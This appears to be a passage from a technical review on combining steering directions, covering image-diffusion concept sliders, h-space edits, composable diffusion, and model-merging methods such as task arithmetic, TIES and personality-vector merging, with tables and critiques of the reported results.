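Timed steering improved fluency but weakened control on LLaDA, and it made the text worse on Dream. On SEDD, it cut perplexity from 91 to 43 with almost no loss of control. Zhou and colleagues report that when they matched the two schedules for control, timed steering gave better text in 82% of comparisons. But when they matched them for text quality, it gave stronger control in only 47%. A schedule with a clearly better trade-off should do better in both tests. They also matched the schedules by coefficient, which automatically favors timed steering because its weights never exceed 1, so it steers less in total.

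On MDLM, constant steering shifted the attributes it wasn't meant to change by up to 57 percentage points, compared with 33 for timed steering. According to the main text, timing consistently reduces these shifts, but according to the caption to the detailed results, the difference "narrows or reverses" on the other models. One possible reason is that in Dream all three attributes form late and at nearly the same time, so a schedule that follows them steers all three at once.

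## Combining sliders and semantic directions in image diffusion models

As with language models, users of image generators may want to combine edits, such as making a face look older and making it smile. Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over anywhere from a few steps to a thousand. At each step, a neural network uses the noisy image and the text prompt to predict the noise in the image, and a sampling rule removes some of that noise. A researcher can add a direction for an attribute to the noise prediction, to an activation inside the network, or to the network's weights. Weight changes are usually low-rank updates, in which the matrix added to a large weight matrix is the product of two much smaller ones.

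### Concept Sliders

A concept slider is a low-rank update that varies one visual property, such as age, rust or weather. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, trained such sliders mainly for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. An age slider needs a neutral prompt and two opposed ones, such as "person", "old person" and "young person". If ε(x, c) is the model's noise prediction for a noisy image x and a prompt c, the training target is

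ε(x, person) + η[ε(x, old person) − ε(x, young person)]

where η sets the strength. The bracket is a contrast between two conditions, like a difference in means, except that the network recomputes it for every noisy image. Training adjusts the slider until the modified model, given only the word "person", predicts the target.

The slider changes a weight matrix W₀ to W₀ + αBA, where B and A are the two small matrices. The user picks α during generation, and a negative value reverses the effect. Several sliders combine by addition:

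W = W₀ + Σ αᵢBᵢAᵢ

In the simplest case, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. For a layer input z, the slider then adds α(a · z)b to the layer's output. Here b acts as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input, much like with the gates that Gurgurov and colleagues trained for language models. Within one layer, the contributions of several sliders add exactly for a given input, but the sliders can still interact because each one changes the inputs to later layers and denoising steps.

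A single pair of prompts can mix attributes. If the model tends to draw old people as men, the contrast between old and young also contains some of the contrast between men and women. Gandikota and colleagues therefore repeat the contrast within each of several groups p, such as races:

η Σ [ε(x, old person, p) − ε(x, young person, p)]

Both prompts in a pair name the same group, so most of what the group contributes cancels. Language-model researchers similarly hold a second attribute fixed in their contrast examples.

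To test this, the team edited 2,500 images for age and measured the share in which the person's apparent race or gender changed. They call this share "interference", but it is a cross-effect because only one slider is active. The table also gives the increase in how well the image matches the age prompt, as measured by CLIP.

| Method | Race or gender changed | Increase in match |
|---|---|---|
| Full slider | 10% | 3.93 |
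| Slider without the group contrasts | 36% | 3.39 |
| Slider without the low-rank limit | 19% | 3.18 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits the model's attention to the prompt | 33% | 1.10 |
| Adding the noise prediction for a second prompt | 38% | 3.14 |

Most of the slider's advantage comes from the group contrasts. Without them, it changed race or gender about as often as adding a noise prediction did, so storing a direction in the weights doesn't by itself keep other attributes fixed. The test also favors the full slider, because it measures the kind of attribute that training held constant. Attributes not listed for training could still change. The full slider did alter the images less overall, with a perceptual distance from the original of 0.06, versus 0.17 without the group contrasts.

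Gandikota and colleagues report that more than 50 sliders can be combined without degrading the image. Their evidence is a series of pictures in which they add one slider at a time, but they don't measure whether the earlier attributes survive. Small side effects on other attributes could accumulate. If ten sliders each changed race or gender in 10% of images, independently of one another, about 65% of images would undergo at least one such change. A weather slider would presumably cause fewer of these changes than an age slider, but the pictures don't show how many fewer.

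### Sliders without training, and sliders without names

*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling et al., 2025) skips the training and computes the target directly at each step, using three noise predictions, one for each prompt. An image took 9.5 seconds this way and 6.5 seconds with a trained slider, but the slider first needed 22 minutes of training, so it would save time overall only after about 440 images. Each additional attribute requires two more predictions per step, so combining ten attributes would take 21, while ten trained sliders would still need only one.

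On ten image concepts, FreeSliders reached a slightly wider range than Concept Sliders (2.85 against 2.54 on a CLIP-based measure) and changed the rest of the image less (0.018 against 0.062 in perceptual distance). However, the FreeSliders formula leaves out the group contrasts, and perceptual distance doesn't measure whether a small change altered someone's apparent gender, so we can't conclude from this comparison that FreeSliders would match the trained slider's 10%.

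Ezra and colleagues also found that equal steps in a slider's setting produce unequal changes in the image, and that each concept stops responding at a different setting. The "smiling" slider kept working up to a setting of 8, while the original tests of Concept Sliders had stopped at 3. To correct this, they try a range of settings and, for each, divide the image's match to the prompt by its distance from the original image. They take the largest setting at which this ratio stays above a threshold, then space the steps below it so that each produces a similar change. On images, this raised the overall score of Concept Sliders from 2.26 to 3.11 and that of their own method from 3.04 to 3.56. The procedure requires 390 test images per concept.

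The procedure calibrates one concept at a time, as Ogasawara and colleagues did when they measured steerable ranges in language models. A second slider could move the point at which the first stops responding. The paper's only evidence on combinations is one set of pictures that varies age and smiling together.

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, find the attributes automatically. They generate about 5,000 images for one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and use CLIP to turn each image into a vector that reflects its content. Principal component analysis of these vectors then gives a set of orthogonal directions. For each direction v, the team trains a slider to minimize

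1 − cos(Δφ, v)

where Δφ is the change that the slider causes in the CLIP vector.

This approach requires the sliders' effects to be orthogonal, whereas the orthogonalization methods for language models require the vectors to be orthogonal. Orthogonal effects are in principle the better target, because orthogonal vectors can still have large cross-effects. But the loss is computed for each slider separately, so it doesn't penalize interactions between them. It also ignores the size of the change each slider makes, so two sliders at the same setting may have very different strengths.

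Gandikota and colleagues tested combinations by turning on three sliders chosen at random from 32. The resulting images were more varied than the original model's and matched the prompt about as well, and people judged them more diverse in 72% of comparisons. Evidently, combining three sliders doesn't usually ruin the image. The results don't show whether all three attributes appear, because a slider that overwrote the other two could also make the images more varied.

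### Directions in the innermost activations

Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then expands it again. In one widely used face model, the coarsest stage is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers in each cell. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) call the activations at this stage h-space and steer the model by adding directions to them.

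Kwon and colleagues found that adding a direction to the noise prediction has almost no effect. Each step of their sampler adds an estimate of the clean image to a term that puts some of the predicted noise back. Raising the noise prediction lowers the first term and raises the second, so the changes nearly cancel. Suppose the clean image's share of the variance rises from 0.50 to 0.51 in one step. Adding 1 unit to the noise prediction then changes the two terms by −0.714 and +0.700, so the image moves by only −0.014. They avoid the cancellation by applying the altered prediction to the first term only. A direction added to the noise prediction then changes the attribute, but one fitted to a single image distorts other images. A direction in h-space has the same effect on different images, which is one reason they chose it.

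Despite this cancellation, a change that persists over many steps can still alter the picture, because the model's ordinary predictions also act through the same small remainder. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) steered in h-space with the altered prediction in both terms and got clear, though weaker, edits.

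Kwon and colleagues also report that scaling a direction in h-space scales its effect, and that adding several directions changes several attributes at once. Haas and colleagues support the second claim with difference-in-means directions, computed from faces that a classifier rated highest and lowest on each attribute. They changed the expression, pose and age of two faces in turn, then added glasses, and all four changes remained visible. These pictures show that directions can be combined successfully, but not that the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

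The same study did measure cross-effects. The team edited one attribute at a time and used CLIP to score five attributes before and after each edit. They then subtracted each direction's projection onto the others and repeated the test.

| Edit | Effect on its own attribute | Largest effect on another | Own effect after projection | Largest other effect after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
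| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Before the projection, adding glasses changed apparent age twice as much as it changed the score for glasses, probably because glasses and age are correlated in the training photographs. The projection cut the average of the 20 cross-effects from 0.36 to 0.12, while the intended effects fell only from 0.48 to 0.41. That is a far larger improvement than Bhandari and colleagues got by orthogonalizing personality vectors in language models. But the age edit still affected glasses almost as much as before, and the glasses edit's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36.

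Unlike ordinary orthogonalization, this projection makes each new direction orthogonal to the other attributes' original directions, but not to the other new directions. If two original directions have a cosine of c, the new ones have a cosine of −c. Adding both new directions still causes no cancellation along either original direction, which helps when combining attributes. Apart from rescaling, the result is the same as solving for the coefficients that give each direction its requested push, as Pan and colleagues did for values in language models.

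A direction in h-space also controls only part of the image. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out that some information bypasses the bottleneck through the U-Net's skip connections, which carry earlier activations straight to later layers. When Haas and colleagues swapped the h-space activations of two images, features such as gender switched but the backgrounds stayed the same. What h-space does encode seems fairly stable during denoising, though. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that activations for different artists' styles stayed in separate clusters at every noise level it examined.

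Adding directions in h-space can damage an image the same way a long sum of steering vectors damages text. Four edits that are orthogonal to each other and to the activation, each half as long as the activation, would make it 41% longer. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *GeoNaviDiff* that the activation's length normally rises and falls with the lengths of the skip-connection activations, and that breaking this link produces visible artifacts. Their method rotates the activation instead, which keeps its length fixed, as ORBIT does in language models. It also computes every edit from the activations of an unedited copy of the image, so errors from one step don't feed into the next edit.

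On faces, the rotation method had an FID of 26.8, compared with 53.9 for the method of Kwon and colleagues. FID measures how far a set of images is from real photographs. The rotation method also scored lower on a measure of unwanted changes outside the edited area, at 0.08 compared with 0.18. The two methods also differ in where their directions come from, so these numbers don't isolate the benefit of a fixed length. Sun and colleagues train on one factor at a time, so it is unclear how well rotations toward several factors would combine.

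### When adding noise predictions is justified

Adding noise predictions has a clearer mathematical meaning than adding activations. Up to scaling, a noise prediction is the negative gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so adding predictions corresponds to multiplying probability distributions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, used this to combine concepts c₁, c₂, … without training:

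ε(x) + Σ wᵢ[ε(x, cᵢ) − ε(x)]

Here ε(x) is the prediction without a prompt. Each bracket acts as a steering vector for one concept, and wᵢ is its coefficient. With every wᵢ equal to 1, the formula corresponds to

p(x | c₁, c₂, …) ∝ p(x) Π [p(x | cᵢ)/p(x)]

This equation holds if the concepts are conditionally independent given the image, meaning that once the image is known, learning that one concept applies doesn't change the probability that the others do.

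Liu and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They specified one to three object positions, or one to three relations between objects, such as a cube to the left of a cylinder. A classifier checked whether each image met every specification. The columns for independent success are calculated from the single-concept results.

| Concepts | All positions correct | Positions, if successes were independent | All relations correct | Relations, if successes were independent |
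|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | – | 60.4% | – |
| 2 | 59.2% | 74.7% | 21.8% | 36.5% |
| 3 | 31.4% | 64.5% | 2.8% | 22.0% |

The results are well below what they would be if each concept failed independently, so adding a concept made the others less likely to appear. For positions, the method still did much better than the best alternative, which scored 7.3% with three objects.

With ordinary text prompts, some failures merged the two objects into a hybrid. Combining a bird with a flower produced an object with a bird's shape and a flower's colors. Liu and colleagues saw this mostly when both objects belonged in the center of the picture.

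Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* that the formula for conditional probabilities can't explain the method's most interesting successes. If one model has seen only images with an object on the left, and another only images with an object on the right, both give zero probability to an image with two objects. The product of their probabilities is then also zero, yet combining such models sometimes works.

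They propose a different standard for success, called projective composition. Each distribution comes with a function that extracts the feature it should contribute, such as the subject or the style. The combination succeeds if each feature has the same distribution in the combined images as in images from the model responsible for that feature. No model needs to have seen the features together.

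Bradley and colleagues prove that adding predictions meets this standard under a condition on the distributions. There must be a common background distribution p_b, and each concept must replace its own set of coordinates, such as the pixels in one corner, while leaving the rest distributed as in the background. The sets must not overlap, and they must be independent of one another. The combined distribution is then proportional to

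p_b(x) Π [pᵢ(x)/p_b(x)]

A picture with two pixels shows why the division matters. In the background distribution, each pixel is independently bright 10% of the time. The first concept raises only the left pixel's chance of being bright, to 90%, and the second does the same for the right pixel. The formula gives a probability of 0.09 × 0.09/0.01 = 0.81 that both pixels are bright, as intended. Multiplying the two distributions without dividing by the background makes each pixel bright only half the time, because its 90% chance of being bright under one concept is offset by its 90% chance of being dark under the other.

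The choice of background can determine whether a combination works. Bradley and colleagues combined up to nine models that each draw one object at a fixed place. With an empty scene as the background, several objects appeared correctly before the results deteriorated. With a background of one object at a random place, the combination failed, and asking for many objects often produced none. Each model's difference from this second background suppresses objects everywhere except at the model's own location, so the models erase one another's objects. With the empty background, each model's difference is zero at the other locations.

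The deterioration with many objects is consistent with the theory, because objects cast shadows on each other and block each other from view, which violates the independence condition. A third version, trained on images with one to five objects, could generate images with more than five, but with artifacts at the highest numbers.

The condition implies that the differences in noise predictions are orthogonal, but orthogonality alone doesn't guarantee success here or with steering vectors.

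Bradley and colleagues prove that the combined distribution is also correct if the concepts separate in a feature space other than pixels, even an unknown one. This could explain why a subject and a style combine well, although both affect the whole image. In Stable Diffusion XL, adding the predictions for "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" worked, while adding those for a dog and a horse gave strange results, because both prompts determine the subject.

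Even a correct combined distribution can be impossible to reach by denoising. The sampler needs the distribution that results from combining first and then adding noise, but adding predictions combines distributions that already have noise added. The results match when the concepts affect separate pixels, or separate coordinates after a rotation of pixel space, but not in general. In one experiment, yellow objects combined with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or gray ones. In theory, all of these pairs can be combined, but more sophisticated samplers also failed on the pairs that didn't work.

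### Similarities to language models and differences

Adding changes in log-odds, which also multiplies probabilities, is the closest counterpart in a language model to adding noise predictions. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of a steering vector and of examples in the prompt add in roughly this way. In both kinds of model, steering requires clean contrasts, and an attribute's response to its coefficient can flatten out at high settings.

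Unlike ordinary language models, image diffusion models denoise repeatedly, forming broad layout early and fine detail late, so a user can leave a slider off until the layout is fixed. *Concept Sliders*, by Gandikota and colleagues, did this and could then use higher settings before the picture lost its structure. The timed steering of diffusion language models relies on the same property. The network also recomputes its prediction at each step from an image that already shows the effects of every active slider, so it can reconcile those effects, whereas a language model that writes from left to right can't revise a word once it has chosen it. Errors can also build up over the denoising steps.

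Image attributes can also occupy separate regions. A hat and a smile affect mostly different pixels, which is close to the condition under which addition provably works. In text, tone and conciseness affect nearly every sentence of a reply, so success in combining objects in different parts of an image is weak evidence that such attributes will combine. Subject and style are a better comparison because both affect the whole image but control different features. A language and a length limit may be closer to that case than "concise" and "expert".

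## Adding weight changes: task arithmetic and model merging

Developers can also combine attributes by adding changes to a model's weights instead of its activations. They fine-tune one copy of the model for each skill, calculate how each copy's weights changed, and add those changes to the original model. This practice, called model merging, needs no further training, and researchers have published many methods for reducing interference between the changes. Only some of their lessons apply to steering vectors, because the effect of a weight change on the activations depends on the input, while a fixed steering vector is the same for every input.

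### Task arithmetic

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the task vector, which is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights θ₀ of the model it started from. A merged model has the weights

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ

where τᵢ is the task vector for task i and λᵢ is its coefficient. With a single task vector and a coefficient of 1, the result is the fine-tuned model itself. In most experiments, Ilharco and colleagues used one coefficient for all the vectors and chose it on held-out data.

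Their main test used versions of CLIP fine-tuned for eight image tasks, such as recognizing cars, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. Merged pairs averaged 98.9% of the specialized models' accuracy, and the best merger of all eight reached 91.2%. Subtracting a task vector also worked. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity.

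Most of the task vectors were nearly orthogonal, except those for similar tasks, such as two that involve reading digits. Ilharco and colleagues suspect that near-orthogonality lets the vectors combine with little interference, although random vectors of the same dimension would be even closer to orthogonal.

### A three-weight example

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam et al., 2023) identifies two causes of interference. One is sign conflict, in which fine-tuning on one task raises a weight and fine-tuning on another lowers it. The other is redundancy. Most of the changes that fine-tuning makes to weights are small and unimportant, and keeping only the largest 20% of them barely affects a single model. But in an average of several models, the small changes dilute the large ones.

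Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest entries, typically 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and elect the sign of the total.
3. Average the entries that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros and entries with the opposite sign.

TIES then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the original weights. In the example below, trimming keeps each task's two largest changes.

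| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 6 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Task B | 0.3 | −5 | 3 |
| Task C | −0.3 | 3 | 5 |
| Plain sum | 6 | 2 | 8.2 |
| Plain average | 2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Entries left after trimming | 6 | 4, −5, 3 | 3, 5 |
| TIES | 6 | 3.5 | 4 |

Only task A needs a large change to weight 1, and the plain average keeps a third of it. The plain sum keeps all of it but overshoots on weight 3, where no task needed more than 5. No single λ fixes both weights, since halving the sum brings weight 3 down to 4.1 but also cuts weight 1 to 3. TIES handles weights 1 and 3 well. On weight 2, where the tasks conflict, it produces a change of +3.5, the opposite sign from the −5 that task B needed.

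On seven language tasks, a merged T5-large model scored 76.9% with TIES and 73.3% with task arithmetic, while the separate models averaged 88.8%. On the smaller T5-base, TIES beat task arithmetic by only 0.7 points.

In another experiment, TIES scored 66.4% when merging eleven sets of small trained vectors that rescale a model's activations. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks at once, the score rose to 72.0%, slightly above the 71.4% of the separate models. Correct signs evidently help, but getting them this way requires the joint training that merging was supposed to replace. TIES's own vote on signs helped much less. Removing it lowered the validation score by 1.1 points, while including the trimmed zeros in the average lowered it by 3.2 and fixing λ at 1 lowered it by 5.2. In this setting, dilution and overall strength mattered more than the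 vote, perhaps because the vote often picks the wrong sign.

### Overlapping subspaces

Interference can also arise between directions that are spread over many weights. Singular value decomposition splits the change to a weight matrix into components of the form σuvᵀ. Each component detects how far the layer's input extends along v and adds a matching amount of u to the output, with strength σ. Suppose two tasks have one component each. When the input is v₁, the merged change pushes the output along u₁ by

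σ₁ + σ₂(v₁ · v₂)(u₁ · u₂)

*Model Merging* (2026) points out that this interference, like interference between steering vectors, depends on the angles between the components' directions. But the formula multiplies two cosines, so tasks can share an output direction without interfering if their components respond to different inputs.

Spectral merging methods change these components directly. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest components of each task, then replaces the output directions and the input directions each with the closest orthogonal set. This is the symmetric orthogonalization that Bhandari and colleagues used on personality vectors, applied to both sides of the matrix. Iso-C instead adds the task vectors and sets every singular value of the sum to their average, so singular values of 9, 2 and 1 all become 4. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) presents this as an alternative to orthogonalization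 that prevents a few dominant directions from outweighing the rest. Iso-C can also amplify weak directions that are mostly noise. *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (2026) splits each task vector into common and unique parts before merging.

### Random dropping and learned coefficients

DARE randomly sets a share p of each task vector's entries to zero and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. At p = 0.5, an entry of 4 becomes either 0 or 8, so it still averages 4, and two vectors change the same weight only a quarter of the time. Fewer weights are therefore in conflict, but the vectors' overall overlap, measured by their inner product, stays the same on average. The cosine between them falls to about 1 − p times its former value only because rescaling lengthens the vectors.

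Other methods tune the coefficients λᵢ. *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025) describes some that do this by minimizing the loss on validation data. Tuning can reduce the influence of a task that dominates the others, but one coefficient per task can't resolve conflicts at individual weights. In the example, reducing task B's coefficient would resolve the conflict over weight 2 in favor of the other tasks, but would also shrink the change that task B needs in weight 3.

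### Recent comparisons

Newer methods don't reliably beat plain addition on current language models. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and, for each one, merged random sets drawn from twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions. They tested the merged models on 16 general benchmarks. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points.

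| Method | 2 models merged | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |

Subspace Boosting raises the weaker singular values of the merged weight change. It did serious damage in small merges but made little difference with twelve models. The twelve-model result is less certain than the others because there is only one possible combination of all twelve.

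Differences in strength may explain much of this ranking. Task arithmetic moved the weights less than 50 units from the original model, while TSV-Merge and Iso-C often moved them 100 to 300 units or more. According to the published formulas, Iso-C can't move the weights farther than the plain sum it starts from would, because replacing a set of numbers with their average never increases the sum of their squares. So the three methods probably ran at different effective strengths, even though λ was 1 for all of them. Hitit and colleagues write that task arithmetic "effectively averages task vectors", and averaging twelve vectors instead of summing them would make the change a twelfth as long. The spectral methods may have failed because they moved the weights too far, just as steering vectors can ruin text when their sum is too long.

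The benchmarks also measure general ability, and the fine-tuned models scored 1.1 points below the originals on average. The study therefore doesn't show how well a merged model keeps the skill each version was trained for. *Souper-Model* (2025) also found that simply averaging carefully selected models was more stable than TIES or DARE, which caused severe losses in areas such as tool use.

### When task vectors don't interfere

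Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, give a formal condition for merging without interference, which they call weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on an input x. The condition has two parts:

- If x is an input for task t, then f(x; θ₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ) = f(x; θ₀ + λₜτₜ).
- If x belongs to none of the tasks, the output is f(x; θ₀), as before merging.

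Ideally, each task vector changes the model only on its own task's inputs. To measure departures from this, the team counted how often the prediction of a model with the relevant task vector changed when a second was added. CLIP's predictions rarely changed at small coefficients, but they changed more often once the coefficients exceeded 1.

A model whose output responds linearly to its weights doesn't necessarily meet this condition. For such a model,

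f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) + τ₁ · g(x) + τ₂ · g(x)

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The two effects add exactly, but the second task vector still changes the output on the first task's inputs unless τ₂ · g(x) is zero there. Suppose g(x) is (1, 0.5) for an input from the first task, τ₁ is (2, 0) and τ₂ is (0, −3). The first vector raises the output by 2 and the second lowers it by 1.5, which removes three quarters of the benefit. The task vectors are orthogonal and the model is linear, yet they interfere through a cross-effect.

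Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues confirmed that linearity isn't enough by fine-tuning linearized models that started from random weights. The smallest model averaged 27.8% accuracy on single tasks, but after they added all eight task vectors it averaged 3.8%, no better than before training. The separation between tasks seems to come from pretraining.

Linearity still helps when a pretrained model already separates the tasks. Fine-tuning in the tangent space means training the model's linear approximation around θ₀. The table shows accuracy after adding eight task vectors, with the share of single-task accuracy in parentheses.

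| Method | Smallest CLIP model | Largest CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% (76.5%) | 85.1% (88.8%) |
| Ordinary task vectors, applied to the linear approximation | 57.1% (81.9%) | 75.2% (90.0%) |
| Fine-tuning in the tangent space | 76.5% (85.4%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

The linear approximation removes interactions between the task vectors, so a merged model keeps more of its single-task accuracy. Applying ordinary task vectors to the approximation lowers the accuracy on each task, because ordinary fine-tuning relies on nonlinear effects. Training the approximation directly recovers most of the lost accuracy.

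Linear training also shows where cross-effects come from. After fine-tuning on examples x₁, x₂, …, the output on a new input x changes by a weighted sum of the products g(xᵢ) · g(x), where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't change the outputs on another task's inputs if their gradients are orthogonal to those of the training examples. In CLIP, the team found that the functions the model used to learn one task were concentrated on that task's images.

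Other work promotes this separation during ordinary fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) identifies a property that produces both disentanglement and orthogonal weight vectors. The property is hard to enforce directly, so the paper's method encourages orthogonality instead. This improved several merging methods.

Weight disentanglement assumes that the tasks have separate inputs. To classify a photograph of a digit, the merged model needs only the digit vector, so it succeeds if the other seven vectors don't affect its output for that photograph. Two traits that must appear in the same reply violate this assumption because both vectors have to act on the same input. Success at merging image tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can combine tones or personality traits.

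### Merging five personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, merged traits that share their inputs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately for a high and a low level of each Big Five trait, using 10,000 dialogues for each, and subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a vector. With a single vector, the correlation between its coefficient and the trait's score was above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a 5-point scale.

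They then merged five vectors at a time, one for each trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. The table shows the average correlation between the requested levels and two measures: answers to an interview version of a personality questionnaire, scored by a GPT model, and the words the merged model used to describe itself.

| Method | Questionnaire | Word use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.83 | 0.29 |
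| Scaling the activity of trait-related neurons | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| TIES | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop in correlation from 0.9 to 0.58 to overlap, since the ten vectors had cosines above 0.3. But they tested single vectors at coefficients up to 2 and merged ones only up to 0.4, because the model followed instructions less well when the five coefficients totaled more than 2. A narrower range lowers a correlation even without interference. If the low-trait vectors count as negative coefficients and the scores scatter equally around the same straight line in both tests, a correlation of 0.95 over the wider range would fall to 0.57 over the narrower one. Comparing each trait's score at 0.4 with and without the other four vectors would be a better test of interference.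 DARE's improvement over plain addition is more informative than the drop in correlation, because both methods used the same narrow range.

The overlap could still limit how strongly the vectors can be applied together. If all five vectors have equal length and every pair has a cosine of 0.3, a shared component makes up 30% of each vector's squared length but 68% of the sum's. Most of the merged change would then come from this shared component rather than from the five distinct traits. Sun and colleagues suggest that the shared component reflects the conversational style and emotional expression of the training dialogues.

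The subtraction experiment supports this. The paper's text says that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the trait, but in the published table it lowered all five traits, with openness falling from 4.24 to 3.44. The model also began to answer that, as an AI, it had no feelings. Subtracting either a high-trait or a low-trait vector apparently removes the tendency they share, which is to talk like a person with a personality.

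Subtracting the low-trait model's weights from the high-trait model's would cancel whatever the two models share, as a difference in means does for activations. *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this to writing style, extracting each direction from models trained on contrasting styles.

### What carries over to steering vectors

Overlap and excessive strength cause similar problems in weights and activations, so in both cases it makes sense as a precaution to use cleaner contrasts and retune the coefficients for each combination.

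TIES's rule for sign conflicts is harder to transfer to steering vectors. Layers apply linear maps that mix the residual stream's coordinates, so opposite signs in one coordinate don't necessarily mean that two steering vectors conflict. For example, (3, 2) and (2, −3) have opposite signs in the second coordinate but are orthogonal, so their sum keeps the full component along each vector. TIES without trimming would produce (2.5, −3), which keeps only 12% of the component along the first vector. For steering vectors, the sign of the inner product is a better guide to cancellation than the signs of individual entries.

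The larger difference is in how the two methods respond to the input. As *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out, adding a steering vector is the same as changing a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to its output. If the layer computes Wh + b, the two interventions give

- steering: Wh + b + αv
- weight change: Wh + b + ΔWh

The steering term is the same for every h, so two fixed steering vectors at the same layer are always both active. The weight term can be large for one input and zero for another, which is how task vectors for different inputs can avoid interfering with each other. A gate narrows this difference by making the strength of the added direction depend on h, as a concept slider does.

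In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and input-dependent changes on six reasoning benchmarks. They trained either a fixed vector at every layer or a small adapter that computes the added vector from the activation. The table shows the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, when the adapter had only one component.

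| Model | Fixed vectors | One-component adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

Adapters that respond to the input did better on three of the four models, although they also had more trainable parameters. With eight components, the gaps on the two smallest models shrank to 0.2 and 0.7 points. Adila and colleagues show mathematically that changing activations can reproduce much of what fine-tuning does when the changes are small, but the match can fail when they are larger. Even fixed vectors came fairly close to fine-tuning here, so a limit on what a fixed vector can do doesn't fully explain the weaker results for combined steering vectors.

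They also trained weight and activation changes together. Without a constraint, both learned much the same directions, and the combination often did worse than the better of the two alone. Forcing their outputs to be orthogonal improved accuracy in seven of nine comparisons, though by only 0.7 points on average across all nine. Orthogonality here makes the two changes learn different things during training, rather than separating them afterward as in merging.

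These results don't show how well steering vectors combine. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) rate adaptation methods by how well the literature supports combining them. They rate low-rank weight updates positively and full fine-tuning negatively. They give steering a mixed rating, citing interference between vectors that aren't orthogonal. As part of their evidence that steering vectors can be combined, they cite Ilharco and colleagues, but those experiments added weight changes, and their main successes involved tasks with separate inputs.
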